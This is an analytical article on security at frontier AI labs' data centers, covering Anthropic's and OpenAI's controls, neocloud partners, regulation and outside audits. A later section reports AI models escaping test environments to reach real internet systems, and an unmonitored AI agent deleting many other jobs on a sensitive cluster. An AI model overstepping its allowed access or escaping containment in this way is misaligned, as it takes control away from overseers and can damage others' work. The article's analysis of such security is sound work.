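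OpenAI's head of data centers, Chris Malone, left in August 2026. He had joined in March 2025, after nearly five years at Meta and more than a decade at Google (Business Today's *OpenAI loses another executive*). By the time he left, OpenAI had divided his job among three executives, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues*. Uday Ruddarraju leads the data center team, Brent Mayo runs construction and delivery, and Spas Lazarov runs engineering. OpenAI says it has "a strong, deeply experienced data center team" (NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Data Center Executive Chris Malone Departs The AI Startup*).

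Malone's departure shows that a lab can hire someone experienced and lose them 17 months later. It doesn't show that security got worse, since nobody has given a reason for it and his successors have until 2028 before the campuses in Georgia and Ohio start running. The new titles don't make clear which of the three would be accountable for an intrusion.

The closest public figure to a security headcount is in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In early April, Anthropic decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defenses, so it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and meanwhile paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

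The figure covers three kinds of work and counts people borrowed from other jobs, so it is a poor guide to the size of the permanent team. Through this work, Anthropic reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, and made its internal services verify each other's identity before communicating. These measures resemble Google's controls, and they restrain Anthropic's own staff and software wherever the machines are. But a site also needs guards around the clock, and a company can't fill those jobs by borrowing product engineers for a few months.

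### Security goals that arrive after the first site

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, Anthropic said on October 19 that physical security and the security of its hardware platform "matter more as our own datacenter buildout and bare-metal deployments ramp up". The deadline for these goals is July 1, 2027, and Anthropic aims to complete a "strong majority" of a longer list of improvements by then. A dedicated site could therefore run for months before some of its protections are ready, and Anthropic could meet its target without finishing all the improvements.

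Anthropic also built a prototype of how its research would work under extreme security. According to its *Previous goals*, the company planned to simulate isolated networks, tightly limited remote connections and matching physical controls at a very small scale. By October it had the prototype and an inventory of the controls it would need. But it had spent most of the effort measuring how much the restrictions slowed people down, and "did not focus on commensurate physical security controls", which a company running its own buildings would most need to learn about.

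The project changed Anthropic's plans. In May the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. In October it planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments soon, and it had begun using some of the controls. Like RAND's design for SL5 sites, the plan was for inference, and Anthropic had not announced a similar plan for training.

In February, Anthropic considered a trial of continuous vetting for people in high-risk jobs but did not choose it. The company may vet them in other ways, but vetting is one of the tasks that grow fastest when a company opens new buildings.

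In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi points out that Anthropic's roadmap contains public goals and no binding commitments. Anthropic can revise the goals, though it has promised to try not to weaken any of them just because it can't meet them. It also says it can't guarantee a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. No operator, including a hyperscaler, could honestly guarantee that.

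### The partners' short record

Most of the companies building sites for the labs came to AI recently. Fluidstack was founded in 2017 and began by renting out other people's spare machines. Crusoe, founded in 2018, used waste gas from oil wells to power bitcoin mining. Nscale emerged from a bitcoin mining business in 2024. Lambda is older, but it sold workstations to researchers before it became a cloud company. Volta's Norwegian contract with Anthropic is much smaller than the reported deals with Nscale and Lambda.

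Companies learn from Bitcoin mining how to find cheap power and cool thousands of machines, but they learn very little about protecting customers' secrets, because a mining machine holds no data worth copying. Few companies with this background have run sites of hundreds of megawatts for long. The most visible example is the site in Abilene, which Crusoe built but may not operate.

Neoclouds commonly offer customers SOC 2 Type II reports or certificates under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. These are worth having, but a report on a company's existing cloud service doesn't cover a building that opened last month with new guards and a different network. Anthropic would need an audit that names its own site.

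Fluidstack did not discuss security when it announced the sites in New York and Texas. It expected the 800 permanent jobs there to pay nearly $144,000 a year on average, or about $115 million in total. That average is high enough to hire skilled technicians, but it doesn't show how many of the jobs are in security.

There is little public record of security incidents at the partners, and nobody has publicly reported a theft of frontier weights from any of the five companies. Competence in this industry evidently varies a lot between companies. Researchers found an unnamed American company renting out AI servers with factory passwords and controllers open to the internet. CoreWeave's red team found a flaw in Supermicro's controllers that other buyers had missed.

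Anthropic, the company adding suppliers fastest, has said much the same. A security blog's summary of its second risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes an appendix that lists several reasons why protecting weights will get harder. These include new computing capacity coming online at providers whose security varies in maturity, and Anthropic closing off legal ways to learn from its models, which makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

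### What the promises cover

Anthropic describes its weight security in these risk reports, while the system cards it publishes with each model focus on what the model can do. The appendix to the February 2026 *Risk Report* lists ten notable controls, and the August edition lists the same ten. These controls work well against a thief who has stolen an Anthropic employee's login, but how well they protect weights at another company's site depends on arrangements that Anthropic hasn't published.

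| Anthropic's control | Thief it hinders | Possible gap at another company's site |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval, hardware security keys, approved devices, hourly logins | Someone using a stolen Anthropic account | The host's administrators may not need an Anthropic account |
| Limits on outgoing data | Someone copying weights over the network | The host may be able to change the limits |
| Restrictions on where weights are stored | Someone making an extra copy | The host runs the storage system |
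| Central logs and automatic alarms | Someone behaving unusually | Anthropic sees only the logs it receives |

None of the ten listed controls covers guards, repairs or firmware. Anthropic presents the list as a selection, so it may have controls for these too. The roadmap's new goals suggest Anthropic knows it needs more of them.

Anthropic's promises once mentioned its hosts. Its 2025 policy required it to document how models would meet the security standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards, and its deputy security chief said that year that every deployment environment got the same protections. Both that statement and the August warning about uneven providers can be true, because Anthropic can apply its own controls everywhere but can't give every host the same guards or habits.

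The rewritten policy left open whether the ASL-3 protections still exclude sophisticated insiders and states that use chains of undisclosed software flaws. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* also confirms that they do, and says the company believes no frontier developer, itself included, can yet stop such attackers. It is still unclear whether the exclusion covers a host's staff, because the meaning of "insider" is disputed.

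Anthropic relies on a hyperscaler for its most sensitive customers. It serves Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, from Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where every user must have at least a Secret clearance and work inside an approved network. A neocloud would need years and a government sponsor to offer the same service.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, included regular audits by outside security firms among its controls. OpenAI added security requirements in August 2026. At the sites OpenAI rents, these requirements will help only to the extent that they bind the companies that administer the machines, such as Oracle at Abilene.

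### Who checks

Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects part of the company's board, has been able to request an outside review of a risk report. The Trust must also approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that the Trust had not requested a review of the August report, and he thought it should at least request one for the next.

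Outside reviewers can disagree with a lab's conclusions. METR, which had access to unpublished material, reviewed the February report's section on automated research and concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk (METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). That review did not cover weight security. The public can't assess weight security either, because in August Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without revealing which six. Anthropic had good reason to hide weaknesses from thieves, but readers can't tell whether a caveat concerns a small exception or a whole class of hosts.

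Anthropic's full-time employees, its board and the Trust can read the complete roadmap. Employees have some incentive to complain about a missed goal, but most of them have never been inside a partner's data center. Anthropic has also promised to embed independent evaluators in the company. They could help if they included people who know how to inspect buildings and firmware, which requires different expertise from testing models.

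### A duty that stays with the developer

Some laws make the developer responsible for security even if it rents the site or someone else runs it. The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The EU's code of practice makes this more specific by asking developers to set a "Security Goal", which xAI now mentions in its framework.

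California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. Anthropic (2026) borrowed that wording for its *Advanced AI Framework*, a proposal for federal rules. Storage matters because a checkpoint can sit on a host's disks for months without anyone running it.

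Neither law sets a tested level of protection such as SL3 or SL4. Under SB 53, stolen weights are a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured, so a developer can comply with the law and still keep a theft from the public for a long time. Anthropic's proposal would count any unauthorized removal of weights. Under either version, a lab would be wise to write matching reporting duties into its leases. Otherwise a landlord might not have to tell the lab about a missing disk, and the lab could fail to report a theft because it didn't know about it.

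### The containment failures of 2026

In 2026 several labs' models got out of their test environments, or found an open connection, and reached real systems on the internet. Critics cite these incidents as evidence that the labs can't run anything securely. Anthropic replied that the cases it reported in July didn't involve its internal security, because they happened in a partner's environment where someone had left internet access open by mistake.

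That defense is less reassuring for a company whose partners will own most of its data centers. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. The earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months, and Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, according to a letter from the office of US Rep. Casar.

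The incidents are mainly relevant to how a lab supervises contractors. A lab that doesn't confirm that a partner has closed a network connection in a test could make the same mistake with the management network at a leased site. The incidents provide little evidence about how a lab would guard a building or check its servers, since nobody stole weights and the labs had deliberately removed the models' usual safeguards for the tests.

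Two lapses inside Anthropic are closer to data center work. For eleven months, a filter against dangerous biology questions was off for the company's feedback contractors, who exchanged about 133 million messages with its models (The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The same setting also turned off the record of what the filter would have caught. A data center has the same weakness if one switch disables both an alarm and its log.

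In the other lapse, an employee set AI agents to work on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover the agents, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic discovered the agents only because the jobs had disappeared. Copying weights deletes nothing, so a thief would not leave that clue.

Anthropic responded much faster than xAI once it knew of a problem. In April 2026, contractors at data-labeling companies obtained an access key and could use a restricted model for about two weeks, but they did not get any weights. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. One of xAI's leaked keys still worked the day after a warning.

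Even 90 minutes could be too long at a data center, because a thief with a connection of ten gigabits per second could move 6.75 terabytes in that time, which may be a complete model. Capping outgoing traffic at 100 megabits per second would limit the thief to about 68 gigabytes. A strict cap can therefore give a new operator more time to respond while its monitoring team is still learning.

### Can a lab buy the experience?

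Labs can afford to hire away the hyperscalers' security staff. Five hundred specialists at $300,000 each would cost $150 million a year. That is about 0.4% of what Anthropic would pay SpaceX at full capacity under the October terms, which is about $3.1 billion a month, or roughly $37 billion a year. The recruits from Google show that such people are willing to move. They can't bring Google's private tools with them, but they know what the tools must do and which mistakes Google made while building them.

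A site with one purpose should also be easier to defend. Monitoring staff at a shared cloud see thousands of customers doing unusual but legitimate things. At a site that only serves Claude, staff can learn what normal traffic looks like, approve a short list of programs and treat everything else as suspicious. They also have fewer kinds of equipment to patch. But because the equipment is so uniform, one undiscovered flaw may affect every server in the building.

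This is a good argument for a lab that runs one or two large sites with the same machines and the same staff. OpenAI's Georgia campus could become such a site. The argument is much weaker for Anthropic as a whole, which uses chips from four makers and around ten suppliers. Each new landlord brings different guards, contractors and repair procedures, and Anthropic's security staff have to learn all of them. Such a lab could have its best people run one site for its unreleased models, and accept that the others will be less secure.

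Hiring also takes longer than calculated because new staff have to practice together in the actual building, and they can't do that until it exists. The riskiest months are probably the first ones, when construction crews are still on site and the lab is eager to start using the chips.

### What an outside audit would need to examine

Contracts and access lists can show who is responsible for a site, but an auditor would have to watch those people work to judge how well they do the job.

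1. **The choice of sites.** The auditor should receive a list of every place that holds a copy of the weights and pick the sites to visit, including a neocloud's. A lab that chose the sites would naturally offer its best one.
2. **A break-in without warning.** Testers should try to enter the machine rooms, attach a harmless device to a server and send a large dummy file out of the building. The auditor should time how long the staff take to notice each attempt and to stop it.
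3. **The slowest patch.** An average hides the machines that matter, so the auditor should find the last server to receive each urgent fix and ask why it waited.
4. **The night shift.** The auditor should visit at 3 a.m. on a holiday and give the person who approves risky commands a harmful one, to see whether that person recognizes it.
5. **Contractors' files.** A random sample should include cleaners and repair crews hired through other companies. The auditor should compare the date of each person's vetting with the date of their first entry.
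6. **Alarms that someone can silence.** For each important alarm, the auditor should find out who can turn it off, and confirm that doing so leaves a record that this person can't delete.
7. **A rehearsed emergency.** The staff should replace the encryption keys, cut off a compromised administrator and recover the service while the auditor watches.
8. **The hidden caveats.** The auditor should read the unredacted reports and publish, for each control, whether it works at all of the lab's hosts or only at some. That would tell a thief very little.

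The auditor should return after a year, or sooner if the site changes hands or loses many of its staff. All of this requires access that only the landlord can grant, so the lease has to include the right to inspect. Anthropic and OpenAI are now signing leases of up to 20 years, and a landlord has little reason to add the right after signing.
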